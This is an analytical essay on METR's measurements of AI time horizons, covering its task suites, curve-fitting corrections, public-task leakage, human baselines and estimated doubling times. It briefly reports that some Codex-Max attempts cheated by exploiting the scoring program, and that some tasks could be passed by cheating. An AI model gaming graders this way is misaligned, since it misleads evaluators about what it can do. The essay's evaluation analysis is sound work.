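METR attributed the gap to Opus 4.5's flatter success curve, which results from the model doing unusually well on long tasks. The slope β is about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had the same 80% time horizon but a curve as steep as GPT-5's, its 50% time horizon would be only about 142 minutes.

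This doesn't mean that AI models stopped becoming more reliable. Kwa points out that the 80% time horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model does better on very hard tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower its 80% time horizon even if it does no worse on easy tasks. Still, the evidence for faster growth in late 2025 depends a lot on how Opus 4.5 did on a few long tasks.

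### Too few tasks where the progress happened

During 2025, the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five. Only 14 tasks in TH1 take people between one and four hours, as a commenter on the Opus 4.5 post noted. That is a small number for the range that mattered most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* misreported this figure as the number of samples in the whole test.

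By a rough calculation, if a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that corresponds to almost a factor of two in task length. The actual error is smaller because shorter and longer tasks also help determine the curve. Kwa still puts METR's usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5.

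The tasks also differ in subject. Most of those between two and four hours are about cybersecurity, and according to another comment on the same post, Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of them but about half of the tasks that take four to 16 hours. When a model does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones, there is no clear length at which it starts to fail, and the fitted time horizon then depends on which subjects are common at each length.

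METR's report on Codex-Max illustrates how sensitive the results are to a small number of attempts or tasks. METR counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that METR found to be broken or ambiguous raised the final figure from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

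Leaving out the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same 28%, so the growth between the two models did not change. Leaving them out might change a longer trend, though, because GPT-4 would probably have failed most of these tasks even without the faults.

A small sample makes the slope noisy, much more so for 2025 alone than for the six-year trend, but doesn't bias it in any particular direction. Kwa accepts this form of the objection. METR made only as many tasks as it needed for a robust long-run result, because making them and timing people on them is very expensive. He considers 170 tasks enough for the original paper, but says the lack of tasks over two hours is becoming a problem for new models.

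### Training towards the test

METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so AI companies know which skills HCAST tests. Training a model on cybersecurity contests and machine learning code would lengthen its measured time horizon. Companies have good commercial reasons to train on such work, so this could happen without anyone trying to do well on METR's chart.

Some models may have seen the answers. Witkin notes that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He could match 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite with their privacy ratings. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

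Unlike a small sample, leaked tasks would bias the slope upwards, because later models could have trained on tasks written after earlier models finished training. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by a programmer who created a task in April 2024, which models older than GPT-4o can't have seen. The contributor suspected that leaked tasks might explain why growth appears to speed up at about that time.

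To check, the contributor recalculated the trend using only tasks that METR had kept fully private. The first attempt delayed the forecast date for month-long tasks by about a decade, to 2039. METR researchers replied that the filter had also removed the SWAA tasks, which are private too, and with them all the models from before 2023. With the SWAA tasks restored, the delay was about half a year for the full series and two years for the trend since GPT-4o.

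The larger delay for recent models is only weak evidence that public tasks exaggerated the speed-up, because just 32 of the private tasks are from HCAST. A co-author of the paper ran his own version with private tasks and SWAA, and got a doubling time of about eight months with very wide error bars. With only the 32 tasks and the 2024 and 2025 models, the 80% interval for when models will be able to do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. So the long-run trend doesn't depend on public tasks, but there are too few private tasks to test the recent trend.

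METR later repeated the comparison on its larger suite, about 15% of which is public. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most models have similar time horizons with and without the public tasks. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose time horizon falls by 40% without them.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin thinks METR's headline numbers are misleading because its tasks are tidy. No model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have presented this as its main result.

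METR agrees that its tasks are easier for AI than real work. In 2025 it gave an AI agent real tasks from open-source projects, and found that the code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a review by a person. In its report on Codex-Max, METR added that agents which could solve hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Time horizons also vary between subjects. According to Kwa's note, they are about as long for maths as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface.

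If real tasks are harder by a constant factor, time horizons on them are shorter but grow at the same rate. The growth rate would differ only if AI models were improving more slowly on messy work.

AI may be improving faster on METR's tasks than on most real work because a program can check the results. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final result is right, works best on such tasks. The commenter on o3's result guessed that the time horizon would double every three to four months on them, but only every seven months on more realistic tasks. If so, METR's measurements of a speed-up would be correct, but they would be a poor guide to AI progress on most real work.

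Kwa's note supports the premise of this argument. Any task that a program can grade can also become training material, so METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than the AI companies' training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance. He admits that this is hard. Kwa and colleagues did find that success rates rose about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks, but their data end in early 2025, before most of the growth that needs explaining.

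### The human times

Witkin mainly objects to the human baselines. METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly.

If the people METR timed were too slow by the same factor on every task, the growth rate would be unchanged, but Witkin argues that the errors are unlikely to be so uniform. An expert in the right subject might finish a long task much faster than they did, but could save less on a very short one. Better baselines would then reduce the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones, and AI progress would look slower.

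Other errors go in the opposite direction. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks more than that of long ones, which makes older models such as GPT-4 look better and the trend since 2023 look flatter than it is.

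The tasks without baselines are a bigger worry. The HCAST contributor's own task had no successful baseline, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had hired. METR paid both of them more for higher hour counts. The contributor says they were honest, but the dataset lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If estimates for hard tasks are generally too long, the best models get too much credit for passing them, and the slope is too steep.

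When the contributor reanalyzed the original data, removing all the tasks with estimated lengths barely changed the results, possibly because the models of early 2025 failed most of these tasks anyway, so their lengths made no difference. The contributor warned that this might not be true of the next year's models.

Kwa replies that errors in the human times hardly affect the doubling time, even if they are larger for longer tasks, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This is right for the six-year trend. Suppose the long tasks really take people half as long as METR estimates, and this halves Opus 4.5's time horizon but leaves those of the older models unchanged. The doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would rise from 189 days to 205. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 it would rise from 115 days to 200, and nearly all of the apparent speed-up would disappear.

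Kwa acknowledges this problem too in his note, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham. Since most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025. In TH1, people had been timed on only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa expected METR to add most of the remaining HCAST tasks soon. That would enlarge the sample but wouldn't solve this problem unless METR also timed people on the long tasks.

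## January 2026: how a changed set of tasks made the recent trend steeper

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, and moved its evaluations to different software. It then remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had tested on TH1. The time horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days. The 165-day and 131-day estimates cover mostly the same models, so the steeper recent trend comes mainly from the change in how METR measured them.

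### What METR changed

METR mainly needed longer tasks. Those behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, and the best models were starting to pass them. METR added 73 tasks, all of them HCAST tasks that weren't in the original paper but had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others. Here is how the two suites compare:

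| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| All tasks without a usable human time | 21 | about 66 |

Of the 53 revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new figure for how long humans take, and 13 got both. METR generally revised or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or an AI could easily pass it by cheating.

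The last row of the table shows that a larger share of task lengths in the larger suite are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, up from 12% in TH1, and used an expert's estimate instead. Excluding the SWAA tasks, the share doubled from a fifth to two fifths. TH1.1 therefore has 96 longer tasks with timed attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, also takes 96 tasks from TH1.1.

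METR didn't rerun the other 19 models. Some were no longer publicly available. Others were far from the frontier when they came out, so they were unlikely to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

### Lower values for old models, higher values for new ones

METR published the following time horizons, in minutes, for models it measured on both suites:

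| Model | Released | TH1 (confidence interval) | TH1.1 (confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (updated) | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) | about −45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
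| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the time horizons that were under ten minutes and raised those of about an hour or more, which makes the trend line steeper. If TH1.1 were simply harder or easier than TH1, all the time horizons would have moved in the same direction and the slope would have stayed the same.

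METR notes that the new values generally fall inside the old confidence intervals. The one exception in this table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new time horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. On TH1, its time horizon was 57% longer than that of the March 2023 version. On TH1.1 the two are practically equal, which removes most of a doubling from the growth measured in 2023.

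At the end of 2025, however, the changed tasks made growth look slower. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on TH1, but only 1.5 times as long on TH1.1. Much of the progress that had seemed to come suddenly in November 2025 now appears to have come earlier, with GPT-5.

### The doubling times

METR's fits to the two sets of results give these doubling times. The growth per year follows from them:

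| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (stitched series) | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, at 131 days instead of 165. Because the growth rate is proportional to one divided by the doubling time, it is 26% higher (165/131 is 1.26).

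The two fits use different sets of models, 17 frontier models for TH1 and 11 for TH1.1, which could account for some of the difference. To check this, we can use only the seven models in the table that set a record on both suites (all except Opus 4). A straight line through the logarithms of their time horizons has a doubling time of 165 days with the TH1 values and 131 days with the TH1.1 values. These match METR's figures, so the choice of models doesn't explain the change.

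Most of the change comes from the old models. This is easiest to see with just two points, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which came out 986 days apart. The doubling time between them is

D = 986 / log₂(h₂/h₁),

where h₁ and h₂ are their time horizons. On TH1, the time horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes, which is 5.74 doublings of 172 days each. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.51 doublings of 151 days each. Lowering GPT-4 adds 0.63 doublings and raising Opus 4.5 adds 0.15, so about four fifths of the change comes from GPT-4. If METR had changed only GPT-4's value, the doubling time would be 155 days. If it had changed only Opus 4.5's, it would be 167.

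The two-point calculation understates the overall change because the time horizons of GPT-4o and the November 2023 GPT-4 fell more than the first GPT-4's. In the line through seven models, the lower time horizons of the three oldest account for about three quarters of the increase in slope.

Surprisingly, the new suite changes the trend for 2023 and 2024 more than the trend for 2025, even though METR changed the suite mainly to measure the newest models better. From the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time falls from 211 days on the old suite (TH1) to 174 on the new one (TH1.1). From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it falls only from 115 days to 113. If the second period ends at GPT-5 instead of Opus 4.5, the doubling time falls from 126 days to 89, because GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose more than any other model's under the new suite.

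### Why the long-run figure stayed the same

METR has no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their TH1 values with the TH1.1 values of later models. The doubling time of this combined series differs from that of TH1 by less than a day. This agreement is weak evidence that the trend is stable, because both series share their first three points.

The lower values for GPT-4 also have opposite effects on the two halves of the series. Dividing it at the first GPT-4 gives:

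| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, stitched series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to March 2023) | 203 days | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 (March 2023 to November 2025) | 172 days | 151 days |
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | 189 days | 187 days |

A lower estimate of GPT-4's time horizon makes growth before GPT-4 look slower and growth after it look faster. The two ends of the trend hardly move, so the average growth rate stays almost the same, but the trend bends more. On TH1, growth was 18% faster in the second period than in the first, compared with 47% faster in the stitched series. METR reports a slightly lower R² for a straight-line fit to the stitched series, as we would expect if the trend bends more.

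Rerunning the oldest models on TH1.1 would probably not make the trend line straight. The time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend only on SWAA, and TH1.1 has as many SWAA tasks as TH1. The effect on GPT-3.5 is less clear, because it had some success on HCAST. If its time horizon fell as GPT-4's did, growth from 2022 onwards would look even faster.

### The change of software

METR changed its software at the same time as its tasks, so it had to check which change made the trend steeper. It switched from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program by the UK AI Security Institute. Both programs run AI models through the tasks and record the results, but they come with different scaffolds and prompts, which can affect how well a model does.

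METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both programs, and three of them on the TH1.1 tasks as well. These are their time horizons in minutes:

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
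| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

The last column differs by a few minutes from METR's main list, which gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 for o3.

On the TH1 tasks, three of the time horizons were shorter with Inspect than with Vivaria, and two were longer. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Of the individual tasks, 51 had higher scores with Vivaria and 31 with Inspect, but only three of these differences were statistically significant. METR found no pattern among the tasks with the largest differences.

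METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. It explains none of the fall for the first GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI retired it. For o3, Inspect lowered the time horizon on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones, so o3's increase from 94 to 121 minutes must come from the tasks or from chance.

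The software may have mattered more for the other two old models. GPT-4o's time horizon on the old tasks fell 35% when METR changed only the software. METR published no such comparison for the November 2023 GPT-4, but we can make a rough guess. If the new tasks lowered its time horizon by 35%, as they did for the March version, it would have fallen from 8.5 minutes to about 5.5. The remaining drop to 3.6 minutes would be another 35%, the same as GPT-4o's drop from the software change.

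Even so, the effect on the trend since 2023 is small. With time horizons of 5.5 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 and 6 minutes for GPT-4o (its value with Vivaria on the new tasks), the trend line through seven models has a doubling time of 136 days instead of 131. The change in tasks still accounts for most of the fall from 165 days.

The software change affects the trend since 2024 more, because that trend starts with GPT-4o. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the doubling time on the old tasks is 113 days with Vivaria and 102 days with Inspect. Adding the new tasks shortens it to 93 days. By this comparison, the software accounts for about half of the total decrease, although it affected GPT-4o less on the new tasks, where the model's time horizon fell only from 6 minutes to 5.

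### Better measurement or a different quantity

TH1.1 is clearly better than TH1 in some ways. It has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, which are the tasks that separate the newest models. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its time horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. Repairing faulty tasks should also help strong models more than weak ones. If these improvements fully explained the steeper trend, growth since 2023 would always have been faster than METR estimated with TH1.

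But the measurements got more precise only for the newest models. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of the interval's upper limit to its lower limit fell from 11.5 to 4.3. For the first GPT-4 it rose from 4.1 to 4.3, and for the November 2023 version from 4.0 to 4.7. So most of the steepening comes from models whose time horizons METR can't measure any more precisely than before.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a reason why these values are so unstable. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with length from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty increases steadily over most of the range but barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 4-minute one.

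All the GPT-4 and GPT-4o time horizons, old and new, fall in this flat region, where a small difference in performance can correspond to a large difference in minutes. On METR's curve, with a slope β of 1, lowering GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes corresponds to lowering its chance of passing a 5.4-minute task from 50% to 39%. A relatively small number of new or revised tasks could produce a difference like that. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predict results on held-out tasks better than METR's do, and they put some of the time horizons in this range outside METR's confidence intervals.

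This also affects how to interpret growth in time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the flat region in 2024, between GPT-4o and o1, so the shape of the scale might explain the fast growth that year.

Another of their results counts against this suspicion. Their method also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't have to be converted into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores are almost identical to the time horizons on METR's chart. They think the two match because METR's straight-line assumption is close enough to right over the whole suite, and each model's result depends on all the tasks. So the time horizons of the GPT-4 generation may be wrong in minutes, but on the TH1.1 tasks, ability seems to have grown about as steeply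 as METR's chart shows.

METR thinks TH1 and TH1.1 probably differ because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. For example, new tasks of a few minutes might be harder for AI than old ones of the same length, while new tasks of several hours might be easier. Old models' time horizons would then fall and new models' would rise, even if the new tasks were just as well made as the old ones. METR calls this a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite enough of an improvement overall to justify a slight change in what is measured.

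The confidence intervals support METR's view, even though the new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the TH1 interval for models since 2023, which begins at 129. The old doubling time of 165 days is outside the TH1.1 interval, which ends at 161. METR also points out that these intervals show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since 155 of the 170 old tasks are still in the suite, 53 of them revised, we should expect the doubling time to change less than the intervals allow.

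Anyone who uses METR's growth rate as an input has to choose between these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 131-day doubling time because it covers the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. At that rate, the natural logarithm of the time horizon grows by 1.93 per year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. TH1's 165 days for the same period would give 1.53, below the bottom of that range.

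*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports another result that depends on the task suite. Zhao estimated whether an AI's risk of failing rises or falls as it gets further into a task, based on how often repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome. For five frontier models on TH1, the results are evidence against a risk that stays level or falls on average, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. On TH1.1, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times, so the larger share of estimated task lengths seems to matter.

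Other properties hardly changed. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring an AI to succeed in all of four attempts, instead of a single attempt, shortens the time horizon by an average factor of 2.33 on TH1 and 2.39 on TH1.1.

Growth was faster in recent years than over the whole period on both suites, but the size of the increase differs. For models since 2024, growth is 80% faster than the long-run rate on TH1 and 120% faster on TH1.1, so about two thirds of the increase was present before METR changed the tasks. For models since 2023, growth is 18% faster on TH1 and 50% faster on TH1.1, so only a little over a third was present before the change. The case for faster growth since 2023 therefore depends mostly on the new suite. The case for faster growth since 2024 doesn't, though it still needs a statistical test.

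METR revised the TH1.1 values again in March 2026, when it corrected an error in its curve fitting and lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. In its note on the correction, METR (2026) identifies task choice, rather than statistical method, as the main source of uncertainty in its results. The choice of tasks often changes a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

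## February and March 2026: a corrected error and the effect of other modelling choices

On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, more than twice the previous record. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Both figures appear in versions of Wikipedia's *METR* article.

Lee thinks Opus 4.6's score did much to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up. On 20 March, METR published a note on how other defensible ways of analyzing the same data would change its results. Most of them lower Opus 4.6's time horizon further and change those of older models much less, so they also make recent growth look slower.

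### The penalty on steep curves

METR's program is supposed to find the time horizon h and slope β that make a model's passes and fails most likely. Until March it instead maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty that grows with β, so the program chose a flatter curve than the one that fits the data best. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

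Flattening the curve also moved its midpoint in this case, because the program adjusts h until the curve predicts the right overall success rate. As the curve flattens, it therefore pivots around a point somewhere among the tasks, usually not the 50% point.

Opus 4.6 passes most of the tasks, so its curve pivots at a success rate well above 50%. Reconstructed from the published 50% and 80% time horizons, its curve has a slope β of about 0.53 with the penalty and 0.60 without it. The two versions cross at a task length of roughly two and a half hours, where both give a success rate of about 70%. For longer tasks, the flatter curve with the penalty gives higher success rates, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

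For a weak model, a flatter curve lowers the time horizon instead. If a model passes 20% of 15-minute tasks and its curve pivots there, its time horizon is 3.75 minutes when β is 1 and 3.2 minutes when β is 0.9. The curve with the lower β rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

The penalty therefore lengthened the time horizons of the newest models and shortened those of the oldest, which made the trend steeper. Here are the values for three recent models. The older ones come from Wikipedia, and the corrected ones from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reports the contents of METR's data file in October 2026:

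| Model | Time horizon, with penalty | Time horizon, corrected | 80% time horizon, with penalty | 80% time horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 4.9 hours | 42 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours | 5.9 hours | 55 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours | 63 minutes | 70 minutes |

The correction lowers the 50% time horizon by 8% for Opus 4.5, 10% for GPT-5.2 and 17% for Opus 4.6, so the longest time horizon, that of Opus 4.6, changes most. All the 80% time horizons rise, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops. METR notes that the 80% time horizons of earlier models rose more than those of recent ones. The correction therefore also slows the growth in 80% time horizons.

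These are small changes by the standards of this measure. METR (2026) had already warned in its January note on limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The correction to Opus 4.5 also has little effect on the long trend, lengthening the doubling time measured from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 by about three days. By comparison, the new tasks in January had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by more than a month.

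METR's reported doubling time did not go up. Metavert gives it as about 129 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158, compared with 131 days in January. The likely reason is that METR had meanwhile added new models such as Opus 4.6, which lie above the earlier trend and pull up the recent end of the line.

### Failures on very short tasks

Even without the penalty, the curves are arguably too flat. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve fits these failures poorly because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks.

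METR demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the model's real ones, yet its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

For a one-minute task, the curve for the real results gives Opus 4.6 about a 1 in 50 chance of failing, while the steeper curve for the altered results gives about 1 in 400. If the model actually fails such a task, that failure was eight times less likely under the steeper curve, and the fitting program penalizes that curve heavily. A few unexpected failures are enough to make the flatter curve the better overall fit, even when the steeper one would describe the long tasks better.

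Results on long tasks don't correct this, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours for Opus 4.6 to fail. A curve flattened by failures on one-minute tasks can therefore stay above 50% out to 12 hours. Only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter time horizon when METR altered the results in this way, which METR attributes to the model being closest to the end of the suite. For a model with a one-hour time horizon, the suite has many shorter and longer tasks, and results on these limit how far the curve can shift.

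So some of Opus 4.6's lead over its predecessors comes from how the logistic curve treats mistakes on short tasks, which provide almost no evidence about performance on long ones. It is hard to tell how much, because the altered results exaggerate in the other direction by assuming that models never fail a short task, which is true of no model. METR made the change to expose the problem, not to propose 9 hours as the true value.

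### Other success curves

METR then tried about ten other ways of turning success rates into a time horizon. Several of them allow for a few failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate is at least 1 in 200 even on the easiest task, which is about how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. A third uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis and treats a failed task as a death. Gus Hamilton had already tried this approach on METR's data.

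Some of the methods do not assume a fixed shape. For each task length, the simplest one averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of that length.

For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and 2 for the 80% time horizon. Most of these methods lower the 50% time horizon, by up to 35% for recent models. Estimates for older models generally change less.

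One alternative gives all models the same slope. METR first tested whether a penalty would help if it pulled each model's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. The stronger the pull, the better the curves predicted results that weren't used to fit them, so METR took the pull to its limit and fitted a single slope, β, for all models.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each model's curve to the rest, and used it to predict the results on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the curve would have been fitted to similar tasks from the same family. The shared slope had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures. METR concludes that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit. Most of the other logistic curves, including the one with the penalty,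 did about equally well, so the test does little to distinguish between them.

With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes (calculated from percentages in METR's note), 30% less than the official figure. The shared slope (β) is roughly 0.84, much steeper than Opus 4.6's own 0.60. The first GPT-4 had a slope of about 0.8 even with the penalty, so its time horizon should change much less. The shared-slope method, which predicts best, therefore also gives slower recent growth.

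Giving every model the same slope also removes a puzzle from late 2025, when Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon but not for the 80% one. With a shared slope, every model's 80% time horizon is the same fraction of its 50% time horizon, here about a fifth, so the two must grow at the same rate. But models may not really share a slope. Opus 4.6 might be unusually good at long tasks for its reliability on short ones, and a shared slope would hide that. The test suggests only that the suite is too small to measure such differences well.

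An independent reanalysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, shows which trends remain when a different curve is fitted. It uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that success rates don't rise as tasks get longer. It estimates a time horizon of 3.1 minutes for GPT-4 and 6.2 hours for GPT-5.2, so the time horizon doubled every 145 days between the two models. METR's values with the penalty, 3.5 minutes and 6.6 hours, give a doubling time of 147 days.

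But isotonic regression gives GPT-4o a time horizon of 8.5 minutes, instead of the 6 that Wikipedia lists as METR's value. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the doubling time is 106 days with isotonic regression and about 96 with METR's values. The choice of curve hardly matters over 33 months, but over these 19 months it changes the doubling time by about ten days, in this case because the values for GPT-4o differ.

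### Public and private tasks

In TH1.1, one SWAA task, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks have public solutions. Every public listing asks AI companies not to train on the tasks. If the newest models had been trained on them anyway, the measured trend would be too steep.

When METR left out the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.5's apparently changed little. If so, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about one and a half times Opus 4.5's on the private tasks, compared with almost two and a half times on the full suite.

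Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five RE-Bench tasks every time. On the other four, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while those of Opus 4.6 were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. These tasks are long, and few other tasks of similar length constrain the curve.

Such a jump on public tasks looks suspicious, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of them, and Anthropic said it hadn't. METR also ran some simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks involve making code or a model as fast or as accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on this kind of optimization in Anthropic's own tests. METR therefore believes the scores are legitimate and takes the episode as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

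That seems right, but it doesn't make the 12-hour figure a good measure of software work in general. If Opus 4.6 improved mostly at optimization problems, its time horizon depends on how many of the long tasks are optimization problems. A year earlier, much of the lead of OpenAI's o3 had also come from RE-Bench. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 is still the best model of its time, but its lead looks much less like a departure from earlier progress.

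### Errors in task lengths

METR is least certain about the effect of errors in the task lengths. For tasks of eight hours or more, most of the lengths are guesses.

Among the tasks with the longest listed times, these errors are mostly overestimates, so they don't cancel out. A task listed at 20 hours might really take 10 hours or 40, but 10 is more likely because the suite contains far more 10-hour tasks than 40-hour ones. When Opus 4.6 passes a 10-hour task that METR lists at 20 hours, it gets credit for a 20-hour task. GPT-4 doesn't benefit from the error because it fails the task.

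METR first tried a crude fix, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened the time horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and those of older models by less. Some time horizons still exceeded eight hours, so METR infers that gross overestimates of the longest tasks don't explain why those horizons are so long. However, the cap wouldn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a six-hour estimate for a task that really takes two.

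Its other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds noise to the data to estimate the effect of the noise already there. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, refitted the curves, and repeated this 200 times for each amount of added noise. It added more noise to guessed lengths than to timed ones, and less to tasks that several people had completed. The more noise METR added, the longer Opus 4.6's time horizon became. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain made the time horizon roughly 1.6 times as long on average. If removing the existing noise has the opposite effect, the true time horizon is 12 hours divided by 1.6, or about 7.5 hours.

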